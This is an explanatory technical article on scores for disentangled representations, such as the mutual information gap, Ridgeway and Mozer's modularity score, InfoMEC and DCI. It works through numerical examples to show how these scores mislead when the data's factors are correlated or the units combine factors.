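# Measuring whether single units encode single factors: mutual information gap, DCI and modularity scores when factors are correlated

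## Units, factors and what it means for a unit to be modular

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that seeks encodings in which separate parts represent separate properties of the data. For example, a program might encode a photograph of a face as a short list of numbers, with one number for face size and another for hairstyle. Researchers have proposed many scores, most of them running from 0 to 1, for how well an encoding does this. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) reviewed these scores and found that they all assume the properties vary independently, which they seldom do in real data. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) notes that yellow bananas are more common than red ones, and that cows stand on grass more often than on sand.

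Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, used a graphics renderer to make 200,000 small colour images of one teapot. Five quantities determined each image: azimuth (the viewing angle around the vertical axis), elevation, and the amounts of red, green and blue in the pot. These are the **factors**, the ground-truth variables that describe the data. The program set their values, so the experimenters knew them exactly, which almost never happens with photographs. A trained network then converted the pixels of each image into ten numbers. Each number is a **unit**, and the map from image to units is the **encoder**. In a brain or a large network, a unit may be a single neuron.

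Some tests use no images or training. The experimenter draws factor values at random and computes the units from them by a formula, such as "unit 1 is twice factor 1". The encoder is then known, so the experimenter can work out in advance what result a good metric should give.

### Three properties and their names

Two groups independently arrived at nearly the same three requirements for a good encoding. Eastwood and Williams proposed the framework now known as DCI, after its three parts. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, used different terms for much the same ideas. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, kept Ridgeway and Mozer's terms and built a new set of scores, InfoMEC, around them.

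| Property | Ridgeway and Mozer | DCI | InfoMEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit depends on at most one factor | modularity | disentanglement | modularity (InfoM) |
| One unit, or a few, carry each factor | compactness | completeness | compactness (InfoC) |
| A predictor, usually a simple one, can read the factors from all the units together | explicitness | informativeness | explicitness (InfoE) |

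The measures differ more than their names suggest, especially in the last row. DCI's informativeness is the error of whatever predictor the tester picks, and a flexible predictor can recover information that a linear one misses. Explicitness in Ridgeway and Mozer's sense requires the information to be easy to read out. They compare two codes that each hold one full bit about a yes/no factor. A straight line separates the "yes" points from the "no" points in the first code but not in the second, so they count the factor as less explicit in the second.

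Modularity can also be defined in two ways. Ridgeway and Mozer require that a unit convey information about at most one factor. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, require that it be a function of at most one factor. They use a neuroscience term, **mixed-selective**, for a unit whose activity depends on several factors. A unit that is a function of one factor meets both requirements if the factors are independent. If that factor is correlated with another, the same unit conveys information about both and fails Ridgeway and Mozer's requirement, even though the encoder has not changed. Much of the trouble with the scores arises because the factors a unit depends on are determined by the encoder alone, whereas the information it conveys also depends on the data.

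A code can be modular without being compact. Suppose one unit equals sin θ and another equals cos θ, where θ is the azimuth of the teapot. Both units are modular because they respond only to azimuth. The code is not compact, however, because it takes both units to determine the azimuth. For example, sin θ is 0.5 at both 30° and 150°, so the cosine is needed to tell those angles apart.

Using more than one unit for an angle θ is hardly a defect, because a single unit holding θ itself would give two almost identical views, at 359° and 1°, values at opposite ends of its scale. Ridgeway and Mozer give this as a reason to leave compactness out of the definition of a disentangled code. Eastwood and Williams saw a similar pattern in trained networks. The most compact of the four methods they compared still used three units for azimuth, and several units resembled sines and cosines. Hsu and colleagues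 add that a code with more active units than factors cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact, and they put modularity first.

### Entropy and mutual information

Many of the scores rest on three quantities from information theory. The **entropy** of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads one time in three has 0.918 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y.

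**Mutual information** is the drop in uncertainty that knowledge of Y brings:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Mutual information is symmetric, I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), and is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Hsu and colleagues prefer it to an ordinary correlation coefficient because it also detects relations that correlation misses. For example, suppose a factor s is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a unit z equals s². The correlation between s and z is zero, but s completely determines z, and their mutual information is 0.918 bits.

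**Conditional mutual information** is what X and Y share for someone who already knows a third variable W:

I(X;Y|W) = H(X|W) − H(X|Y,W)

Conditioning on W can raise or lower the mutual information between X and Y. It falls when X and Y are related only through W. If bananas are yellow, for example, a unit that copies shape carries information about colour, but no further information once shape is known. It rises when Y matters only in combination with W. Let s1 and s2 be independent fair coins, and let a unit be on when they differ and off when they match. The unit depends on both coins but has zero mutual information with either one alone. Given s2, however, it determines s1, so the conditional mutual information is one bit. A pairwise score, computed from one unit and one factor at a time, cannot detect this dependence, but a conditional score can.

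### Why the choice of axes matters

All statements about single units depend on which axes the units are. Suppose two units hold the horizontal position x and the vertical position y of an object, one each. Turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (x + y)/√2,  v = (y − x)/√2

No information is lost, because x = (u − v)/√2 and y = (u + v)/√2, so a predictor that can use both units does as well as before. The code was perfectly modular, but now every unit is mixed-selective, because u and v each depend on both positions.

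In one constructed test in *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023), a rotated code kept a perfect informativeness of 1.00, but its DCI disentanglement was 0.40 and its mutual information gap was 0.17. The mutual information gap measures how far the best unit for a factor leads the runner-up. Eastwood and Williams had already noted a case in which units align with factors only by chance. If the data depend on a linear mixture of factors whose distribution is the same in every direction, analysis of the data can recover the factors only up to an unknown rotation. They write that informativeness is still meaningful in this case, but disentanglement and completeness are not.

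The list of factors is also a choice, and a modularity score is always relative to that list. A position on a field can be described by coordinates x and y or by a distance r and a direction θ, and a code that is modular for one pair is mixed for the other. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) uses this example to argue that without some further assumption there is no principled way to decide which pair is the true one. Independence can be that assumption, since x and y are the natural pair if positions are spread evenly over the field. Without independence, there is no longer that reason to prefer them.

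### Four kinds of joint distribution

"The factors are dependent" covers several situations, and they affect a score differently.

In the simplest case the factors are **independent**, meaning the probability of a combination of values is the product of their individual probabilities, p(s1, s2) = p(s1)p(s2). For example, knowing the teapot's azimuth doesn't help predict how red it is.

Factors may instead be **correlated even though every combination of their values occurs**. For example, cows on sand are rare, but they exist. Roth and colleagues define this precisely using the distribution's support, or **joint range**, which is the set of combinations with probability above zero. The support factorizes when it contains every possible combination of the factors' individual values. Independent factors always have a factorized support, but correlated factors can have one too.

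A **limited joint range** means that some combinations of factor values never occur. Eastwood and Williams drew the five factors of their teapot images independently, then removed images with certain combinations to test the networks on unseen combinations, which cut the training set from 160,000 images to 142,927. In practice, an impossible combination can be hard to tell from a rare one. Twenty yes/no factors make more than a million combinations, and no dataset of ordinary size will contain them all. Roth and colleagues therefore look only at pairs of factors, where the data can plausibly include every combination.

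The last situation is a **functional constraint**, a rule that makes one factor an exact function of others. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, illustrate it with an electrical circuit. One can measure temperature, resistance, current and voltage separately, but resistance follows from temperature, and voltage is current times resistance (V = IR), so only two of the four can vary freely. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives a more everyday example: the hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else add up to 24, so nobody can change one of them alone. When factors merely have a limited joint range, a factor can usually still vary by itself somewhere in the data, but under a functional constraint it never can, and its conditional entropy given the other factors is zero.

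When factors constrain one another, whether a unit counts as modular also depends on which factors are listed. In an electrical circuit, a unit that tracks voltage is modular if voltage is on the list. If the list contains only current and resistance, the same unit is mixed-selective. Joshi and colleagues regard both descriptions of the circuit as legitimate and say that the choice depends on the task.

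### A running example with two yes/no factors

Two yes/no factors, s1 and s2, are enough to see most of what dependence does. Consider three distributions over their four combinations.

| Distribution | both yes | only s1 | only s2 | both no | I(s1;s2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 bits |
| 90% agreement | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.531 bits |
| "Both yes" missing | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.252 bits |

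With 90% agreement, each factor taken alone is a fair coin, so H(s1) = 1 bit. Someone who knows s2 can guess s1 correctly nine times in ten, and the uncertainty left is

H(s1|s2) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

so the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

With "both yes" missing, s1 is "yes" one time in three, and H(s1) = 0.918 bits. If s2 is "yes", which happens a third of the time, s1 must be "no" and no uncertainty remains. If s2 is "no", s1 is equally likely to be either, which leaves 1 bit. The average is

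H(s1|s2) = (1/3)·0 + (2/3)·1 = 0.667 bits

and the mutual information is 0.918 − 0.667 = 0.252 bits, allowing for rounding. By this measure the factors are less dependent than under 90% agreement, even though a whole combination has disappeared. The strength of a dependence and the shape of the joint range are separate matters, and a single figure in bits captures only the strength.

An ideal encoder sets unit z1 equal to s1 and unit z2 equal to s2. Under the independent distribution, z1 carries 1 bit about s1 and nothing about s2. Under 90% agreement, z1 in the same encoder still carries 1 bit about s1, but it also carries 0.531 bits about s2 because s1 does. Conditional information removes this surplus. Once s1 is known, z1 adds no information about s2, so I(z1;s2|s1) = 0. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) makes the same point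 with the example of a unit that encodes only the shape of a banana but is also evidence that the color is yellow.

### Two questions about a score

Joshi and colleagues hold that a score should depend only on the encoder, so it should not change when only the correlations among the factors change. Almudévar and Ortega agree for a perfect encoder, which they think should score 1 however dependent the factors are, but they want an imperfect encoder's score to rise as the factors become more dependent. If a shape unit also picks up some colour, and colour nearly always follows shape, then almost everything in the unit is still information about shape. That describes the unit fairly on the data at hand but is a poor guide to the same unit on data where the correlation no longer holds, so anyone who wants to apply a score from one dataset to another needs the stricter standard of Joshi and colleagues.

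A high modularity score does not by itself show that a developer can delete a capability by switching off the units that carry only that capability (an **ablation**) and leave the rest of the network working as before. The score describes what units carry, but the effect of an ablation depends on how the rest of the network uses them. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found features in language models that scored high on disentanglement, yet changing a single feature often affected many concepts.

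## Scores built on mutual information: MIG, the modularity score and InfoMEC

The mutual information gap, the modularity score and InfoMEC are all computed from a table of the mutual information between each factor and each unit, with a row for each factor and a column for each unit. The gap compares entries along a row and modularity scores compare entries down a column, so the same code can score very high on one and very low on the other. The examples below use independent factors.

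### Normalised information

Bits are hard to compare across factors with different entropies. MPI3D, a collection of photographs of a robot arm, has one factor with two values (the size of the object in the arm's grip) and another with 40 (a coordinate of the arm's position). Their entropies are 1 bit and 5.32 bits. A unit with 0.9 bits about each of them nearly settles the object's size but leaves 83% of the uncertainty about the position. The usual remedy is to divide by the factor's entropy:

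NMI(sᵢ, zⱼ) = I(sᵢ; zⱼ) / H(sᵢ)

This normalised mutual information is the share of the uncertainty about factor i that unit j removes. It is 1 if the unit determines the factor and 0 if the two are independent. Hsu and colleagues divide by the factor's entropy rather than the unit's because the entropy of a continuous unit depends on the scale of measurement and can be negative. But Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, warn that this normalisation favours factors with little entropy, for which a fraction of a bit of mutual information is enough to give a high value.

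The following table describes a code with three units and two factors. Each factor is a fair coin with 1 bit of entropy, so the normalised values equal the values in bits.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Factor 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Unit 1 carries mostly factor 1, unit 3 carries only factor 2, and unit 2 carries both equally.

### The mutual information gap

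Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the mutual information gap, or MIG, in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. For each factor, the gap is the difference between the two highest values of normalised mutual information between a unit and that factor. MIG is the average gap over all factors.

In the example, the gap is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for factor 1 and 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for factor 2, so MIG is 0.45.

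Chen and colleagues give two reasons for subtracting the second-highest value for each factor instead of just averaging the highest values. First, in a rotated code, each unit can hold a fair amount of information about several factors, so the highest values alone may look respectable, but the gap is small because the units are about equally good. Second, if one unit already gives a factor reliably, they see no need for another unit to carry it as well.

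Economy in this sense is compactness, the only property MIG measures. Hsu and colleagues point out that the original MIG paper doesn't mention the distinction between compactness and modularity. Two example codes show how much these properties can differ.

- The sine and cosine of an angle θ form a perfectly modular code. But if θ is spread evenly over the circle, the two units are equally informative about it, so the gap is 0.
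- One unit takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four combinations of two yes/no factors, and another unit is constant. The busy unit carries 1 bit about each factor, and the constant unit carries none. Both gaps are 1 and MIG is perfect, although the busy unit is as mixed as a unit can be.

MIG therefore penalises a mixed-selective unit only if some other unit competes with it for the same factor. Do and Tran noticed this weakness and proposed a variant, JEMMIG, which also counts what else the best unit holds. For factor s, with best unit z and runner-up z′, it is

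JEMMIG(s) = H(z, s) − I(z; s) + I(z′; s)

and lower is better. A unit that simply copies a fair coin gets 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The four-valued unit gets 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, and the extra bit is exactly what it holds about the other factor.

A related fault is that MIG can fall when a mediocre code improves. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, imagine pictures of squares and circles in blue or yellow. Unit 1 is 0 for every blue square, 1 for every yellow circle, and random for the other two kinds, so it predicts either colour or shape correctly 75% of the time and carries 0.19 bits about each. If unit 2 is pure noise, unit 1 is the best unit for both factors and MIG is 0.19. Now suppose unit 2 improves to predict shape correctly 70% of the time, which gives it 0.12 bits about shape. The code is now closer to having one unit per factor, but MIG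 drops to 0.13 because unit 2 is now the runner-up for shape and narrows the gap. Mahon and colleagues propose matching all the factors to different units jointly, to maximise the total information.

### The modularity score

Ridgeway and Mozer work down the columns. For each unit they find the factor about which it has the most information, and they build a template of an ideal unit that has the same amount of information about that factor and none about any other. The score depends on how far the real unit deviates from its template. If the unit has information m₁, m₂, …, mₙ about the n factors, and the largest of these is θ, then

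deviation = (sum of the squares of all the mᵢ except the largest) / ((n − 1) θ²)

The unit's score is 1 minus the deviation, and the code's score is the unweighted average over units. Ridgeway and Mozer measure information in bits and don't divide it by the factors' entropies. The robot-arm unit with 0.9 bits about size and 0.9 bits about position therefore scores 0 if those are the only two factors, even though it nearly determines size and leaves position largely undetermined.

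In the three-unit example:

- Unit 1 has a deviation of 0.1² / 0.9² = 0.012 and scores 0.99.
- Unit 2 has a deviation of 0.4² / 0.4² = 1 and scores 0.
- Unit 3 matches its template and scores 1.

The average is 0.66.

The score is lenient in two ways. Squaring almost eliminates the penalty for small amounts of unwanted information. Unit 1 has a ninth as much information about factor 2 as about factor 1, and loses only about 0.01. Dividing by n − 1 means that a unit scores 0 only if it is equally informative about every factor. A unit that is equally informative about two of ten factors and uninformative about the rest has a deviation of 1/9, so it scores 0.89. That score could easily mislead someone who wants to know whether a unit encodes a single factor, and it gets closer to 1 as the number of factors grows.

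### InfoM and InfoC

Hsu and colleagues use shares instead of gaps or squares. For each unit, InfoM takes the largest normalised value in the column and divides it by the column's total. With n factors this share can't fall below 1/n, so after averaging over units they rescale the result to run from 0 to 1:

InfoM = (average share − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

InfoC, the compactness score, applies the same calculation to the rows. It divides each factor's largest value by the row's total, averages over factors, and rescales with the number of units m in place of n.

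The columns of the example give shares of 0.9/1.0 = 0.9, 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and 0.8/0.8 = 1. Their average is 0.8, so InfoM is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.60. The rows give 0.9/1.3 = 0.692 and 0.8/1.3 = 0.615, which average 0.654, so InfoC is (0.654 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.48.

| Score | Quantity | Averaged over | Property | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | best unit minus runner-up | factors | compactness | 0.45 |
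| Modularity score | 1 minus squared deviation from a one-factor template | units | modularity | 0.66 |
| InfoM | best factor's share of the column | units | modularity | 0.60 |
| InfoC | best unit's share of the row | factors | compactness | 0.48 |

The two modularity figures differ only because of unit 1. After rescaling, its InfoM is 0.80 and its modularity score is 0.99, while both scores are 0 for unit 2 and 1 for unit 3. The difference grows with more factors. The unit that carries two factors out of ten equally has an InfoM of 0.44 and a modularity score of 0.89, assuming the two factors have the same entropy.

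MIG and InfoC have similar values here, but they measure compactness on different scales. If every entry in the table were half as large, MIG would also halve, to 0.225, while InfoC would still be 0.48. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, state more generally that InfoM stays the same if one multiplies a column by a positive constant, and InfoC stays the same if one multiplies a row, so neither measures how much of a factor a unit captures. MIG does reflect this amount, so a low MIG can mean either a weak code or a badly organised one. *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026) shows, for linear models with Gaussian noise, that MIG becomes degenerate as the units lose their information.

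InfoM depends on shares of information, not amounts, so an inactive unit can distort the score. Trained networks often have some inactive units, and any information an estimator finds in them is error. Hsu and colleagues therefore remove these units before computing InfoM and InfoC. They count a discrete unit as inactive if it never changes, and a continuous unit as inactive if its range is less than a twentieth of the widest unit's range.

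The rule matters most for models that shut units down during training, such as the β-VAE. This is an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input into a few units and reconstructs the input from them) with a strong penalty that pushes the units towards independent noise. On Falcor3D, a set of rendered images of one scene under varying light and camera positions, removing the inactive units raised a β-VAE's InfoM from 0.47 to 0.71 and its InfoC from 0.51 to 0.70. To check that the removal was fair, Hsu and colleagues varied the inactive units by hand and found that the decoded images did not change.

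### Explicitness and InfoE

A table that pairs single units with single factors can't show whether a factor is easy to read from the whole code. Both groups measure this separately, with simple predictors that use all the units.

Ridgeway and Mozer train one logistic classifier for each value of each factor, for instance "red" against every other colour. They measure each classifier's area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that it ranks a random red example above a random example of another colour. Explicitness is the average AUC over all factors and values. Guessing gives 0.5, so scores effectively range from 0.5 to 1.

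InfoE rests on predictive V-information, a version of mutual information for an observer who can use only certain predictors. V is the set of predictors allowed. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the predictor in V that predicts the factor from all the units with the lowest average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. That error is H_V(s|z).
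2. Do the same with a constant in place of the units, which gives H_V(s|∅), the uncertainty before looking.
3. Subtract: I_V = H_V(s|∅) − H_V(s|z).
4. Divide by H_V(s|∅), and average the result over the factors.

Hsu and colleagues let V be the class of linear models, with logistic regression for categorical factors and linear regression for numerical ones. For numerical factors, the result equals R², the share of variance explained.

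Restricting the models to linear ones can lower a score even when the units fully determine the factors. Let s1 and s2 be independent fair coins. Unit 1 is on when s1 is heads, and unit 2 is on when the coins differ. Together the units determine s2, so they have 1 bit of ordinary mutual information with it. But s2 is heads when exactly one unit is on, and no straight line separates those cases from the others. The best logistic model can therefore only predict a 50% chance of heads, and the units have zero V-information about s2. InfoE is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Explicitness is 0.75, the average of an AUC of 1 for s1 and 0.5 for s2.

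InfoE also depends on whether the tester treats a factor as categorical or numerical. Gupta and colleagues trained a β-VAE on images of a shape that varied in hue and size. Treating the factors as categories gave an InfoE of 0.951, and treating them as numbers gave 0.788. They attribute the difference to hue being circular, because a linear classifier can divide the circle into sectors but a linear regression can't connect the two ends of the hue scale.

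### Failures that need no correlation

All of the codes so far had independent factors, yet some still received misleading scores. The scores have three further faults that will matter again when the factors are correlated.

**A gap depends only on the two largest values.** If a factor's normalised information is 0.9 in the best unit, 0.4 in the next and 0 in three others, the gap is 0.5. Raising the three zeros to 0.4 spreads the factor over five units instead of two, but the gap stays at 0.5. The best unit's share of the row falls from 0.69 to 0.36, so InfoC falls too. A gap taken down a column would also depend only on the two largest values, which is why Hsu and colleagues chose shares for modularity as well.

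**In InfoM and the modularity score, a unit with little information counts as much as one with a lot.** If both of unit 2's values in the three-unit example fall from 0.4 to 0.004, nearly all the information in the code is in units 1 and 3, which are modular or almost so. InfoM is still 0.60 and the modularity score is still 0.66, because unit 2 still scores 0 and makes up a third of the average. MIG meanwhile rises from 0.45 to 0.80 and InfoC from 0.48 to 0.91.

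Do and Tran encountered this problem with their own measure. They rejected the plain average because it would rank a model with five good units and fifteen noisy ones below a model with five good units and five noisy ones. Instead, they weight each unit by its information. Weighting each column by its total changes InfoM for the altered example to 0.88. DCI also weights its units, by their importance to a predictor. Removing inactive units solves only part of the problem, because the test for inactivity is based on a unit's range rather than its information, so a unit with wide random noise is kept.

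**A unit can combine two factors and have no information about either.** An example is a code whose units 1 and 2 copy two fair coins, s1 and s2, and whose unit 3 is the earlier unit that is on when the coins differ (s1 XOR s2). The rows of the table are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so MIG and InfoC both reach their maximum of 1.

InfoM is undefined here because unit 3's share is 0/0. Unit 3 takes each of its two values half the time, so the rule for inactive units doesn't remove it. If the code skips unit 3's column, InfoM is 1. If estimation error leaves small positive numbers in the column, unit 3's share is computed from those errors and has a third of the weight in the average.

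A common way to avoid the division by zero is to add a small constant to the denominator, as *GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does when computing the modularity score. This is worse, because the deviation of an XOR unit is then zero divided by that constant, and the most mixed unit possible receives a perfect score of 1.

Mahon and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which a factor equals the XOR of two units. Neither unit alone is informative about the factor, but the pair determines it. To detect this, they exclude the unit matched to a factor, train a small neural network to predict the factor from all the other units, and measure how much accuracy drops. They report that such hidden encodings occur in trained models, not just in constructed examples. Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, treat the problem more generally.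 They divide information into what one variable supplies alone (unique), what several supply equally (redundant), and what appears only in combination (synergistic). All of the XOR unit's information is synergistic, so a table of mutual information between single units and single factors does not capture it.

### Scores of trained models

Hsu and colleagues built InfoMEC to test a new kind of autoencoder, the quantised-latent autoencoder (QLAE), which rounds each unit to one of ten learned values. A strong weight penalty during training favours simple mappings. They reasoned that each value would tend to take on a consistent meaning if the network had only a few to use.

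They compared it with other methods on four image datasets, with twice as many units as factors, and computed the scores from 10,000 samples. On Shapes3D, a set of 480,000 rendered scenes with six factors such as wall colour and object shape, the results were:

| Model | InfoM | InfoE | InfoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| QLAE | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

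A linear model could predict the factors almost perfectly from all three codes, so explicitness does not reveal that the plain autoencoder spreads them over its units. QLAE's InfoC is modest partly because of how the score is calculated. With twelve active units, a perfectly modular code that split each factor evenly between two units would have an InfoC of 0.45 and a MIG of 0. On the harder datasets, QLAE's lead in modularity was smaller but still large: 0.61 against 0.37 on MPI3D, 0.71 against 0.39 on Falcor3D, and 0.78 against 0.42 on Isaac3D.

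In a further test, changing one unit at a time and decoding the result produced visible changes that matched the table. For example, when a rival model's unit had high information about an object's scale and a little about its shape, changing that unit altered the scale steadily and the shape occasionally. This is good evidence that, on these datasets, the table's entries describe what the decoder does with each unit.

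Figures from different papers are harder to compare. Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026), in *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, retrained QLAE on Shapes3D with one and a half units per factor instead of the original two, and got an InfoM of 0.77 instead of 0.95. Their own model, which stores each factor as a pair of long vectors and adds the pairs together, reached 0.85, which is higher than their QLAE result but lower than the original one.

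The older scores are still in use. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) reports modularity and explicitness, and Yang and colleagues report modularity and MIG for a model that learns from videos of robots. The seven factors in their test are the components of a robot's movement. Their model, whose code consists of four groups of numbers, scored 0.86 for modularity, against 0.58 for the best rival. But they added up the information within each group before applying the formula, and treated each rival's whole code as a single group. A single group that describes all seven components can't be modular, so part of the lead comes from how they defined a unit.

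InfoM can also be high when a representation has lost an entire factor, because it averages over units and so leaves out any factor that no unit encodes. Ridgeway and Mozer gave this as a reason to report explicitness alongside modularity. Gupta and colleagues found an example in dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes that vary in form, scale, orientation and position. A β-VAE scored 0.82 for InfoM and 0.88 for InfoC on the full dataset. When the researchers let only scale and orientation vary, a single unit remained active, and it tracked scale. InfoC was then undefined, because its denominator, 1 − 1/m, is zero for one unit. That subset has only 240 images, which inflates estimates of information, but the number of active units doesn't depend on those estimates. Gupta and colleagues therefore also report the normalised information of the best unit for each factor, which is the quantity from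 which MIG subtracts the second-highest value.

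## DCI: scores built on how a predictor uses the units

Scores such as MIG and InfoM start from the information that each unit carries taken alone. DCI starts from a predictor that has all the units at once. Eastwood and Williams trained one predictor for each factor, recorded how heavily it relied on each unit, and collected these importances in a matrix with a row for each unit and a column for each factor. They used two kinds of predictor:

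- **Lasso** is linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. A unit's importance is the absolute value of its weight, once all units and factors have the same variance.
- **A random forest** averages many decision trees, each of which divides the data repeatedly by comparing one unit with a threshold. A unit's importance is the share of all these splits that use it. Carbonneau and colleagues instead use Gini importance, which gives more credit to splits that sort the data better.

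### From importances to scores

Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of unit i for factor j, with m units and n factors. The disentanglement of unit i is one minus the entropy of its row, after rescaling the row to add up to 1:

Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ logₙ Pᵢⱼ

With logarithms to base n, Dᵢ is 1 if unit i matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. The whole code's score is a weighted average, D = Σᵢ ρᵢDᵢ, where ρᵢ is unit i's share of all the importance in the matrix. Completeness applies the same entropy formula to the columns, with logarithms to base m, and takes an unweighted average over factors.

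The following importances repeat the numbers of the earlier three-unit example.

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Dᵢ | Weight ρᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Unit 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.31 |

The weighted average is D = 0.51, and completeness is 0.33. Unit 1 scores much lower on DCI than on the information scores (0.80 for InfoM and 0.99 for the modularity score), because entropy rises steeply once a second factor has any importance. A unit that matters equally for two factors out of ten gets 1 − log₁₀ 2 = 0.70.

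The weights hardly matter here because the three units have similar totals, and a plain average is also 0.51. They matter when the code has an idle unit: adding a fourth row of (0.01, 0.01) lowers the plain average to 0.38 but leaves the weighted average at 0.51. Weighting can also lower the score. Eastwood and Williams applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to their teapot images. With lasso, the ten units had a plain average of 0.39 but a weighted average of 0.29, because the purer units were less important.

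Informativeness is the prediction error. Eastwood and Williams scale it so that always guessing a factor's average gives an error of 1. Carbonneau and colleagues use a score where higher is better, 1 − 6 × (mean squared error), for factors spread evenly between 0 and 1. Random guessing scores 0 on this scale, but a predictor that always answers 0.5 has a mean squared error of 1/12, so it scores 0.5 without using the code.

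### What a joint predictor adds

In the running example with 90% agreement, the ideal encoder's unit z2 carries 0.531 bits about s1, which lowers every pairwise score. But a predictor of s1 that already has z1 gains nothing from z2. Lasso gives z2 a weight of exactly zero, and a tree that always chooses the best split divides the data once by z1 and stops. The importance matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so D is 1. DCI resembles a conditional score in that importance reflects what a unit adds to the others.

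However, the factors a unit helps predict can differ from the factors it depends on. In the earlier code for two fair coins, unit 1 copies s1 and unit 2 is on when the coins differ. Predicting s1 takes only unit 1. Predicting s2 takes both units, and by symmetry a forest divides the importance equally between them. The importance rows for units 1 and 2 are then (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). Unit 1, which depends on one factor, scores 0.08, and unit 2, which depends on both, scores a perfect 1. The overall D of 0.31 is correctly low, since one unit does mix the factors, but the low unit score goes to the wrong unit.

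A joint predictor can also hide a mixed unit completely. Suppose units 1 and 2 copy the two coins and unit 3 carries 0.9 bits about each of them. Lasso, or a tree that always chooses the best split, does not use unit 3, so the unit's importance and weight are zero and D is 1. InfoM is 0.67 for the same code because unit 3 makes up a third of the average. This is a serious problem for someone looking for units that are safe to delete, since the rest of the network may well use unit 3 even though the tester's predictor does not. Do and Tran add that even when a code has perfect DCI scores, a unit may hold information about something outside the list of factors.

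### How far the result depends on the predictor

The ideal encoder in the 90% example gets a D of 1 only with certain predictors. Many forests consider a random selection of units at each split and pick the best of them. In the extreme case the selection has one member, so the tree often has to split on z2 before it reaches z1. *Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests* (2016) gives a formula, which Louppe and colleagues proved in 2013, for the importances in such fully random forests with unlimited data. With two units it becomes

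importance of z1 for s1 = ½ I(z1;s1) + ½ I(z1;s1|z2)

and likewise for z2. The formula holds for fully grown trees, categorical data and importances measured as reductions in entropy, as *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (2021) explains. For s1, it gives z1 an importance of ½(1) + ½(0.469) = 0.73 and z2 an importance of ½(0.531) + ½(0) = 0.27. Together they make up the 1 bit that the units carry about s1. Each row of the matrix now holds 0.73 and 0.27, and D is 0.17. The encoder and the data have not changed, only a setting of the forest.

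Less randomness can lead to **masking**, in which a slightly better unit is chosen for every split and a nearly equal one gets no importance, as *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) describes. According to *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), randomness reduces masking but doesn't eliminate it. Lasso has a similar weakness. When Carbonneau and colleagues encoded each factor in two identical units, and then in four, lasso gave a perfect completeness of 1.0 both times because it discarded the copies. A random forest gave 0.7 and 0.4, close to the 0.67 and 0.33 that the formula yields if the copies share the importance equally.

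When factors are correlated, noise in the units also spreads importance to the wrong units, even if the predictor is well fitted. If z1 is a slightly noisy copy of s1, then z2 helps predict s1 because it helps separate signal from noise. For example, if the two factors with 90% agreement (a correlation of 0.8) are encoded by units with independent noise of a tenth of the factors' variance, ordinary least squares gives the wrong unit 15% of the importance for each factor, and D falls to 0.39. With independent factors, the same noisy units would get a D of 1.

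These problems reflect a general difficulty with forest importances. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proved that they divide the variance of the output cleanly if the inputs are independent and do not interact. For dependent inputs, he calls importance "intrinsically ill-defined". In DCI the inputs are the units, and the units of a good encoder are dependent whenever the factors are.

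The choice of predictor also affects scores on ordinary data. In Eastwood and Williams's comparison, switching from lasso to a random forest raised every disentanglement score and changed the informativeness ranking.

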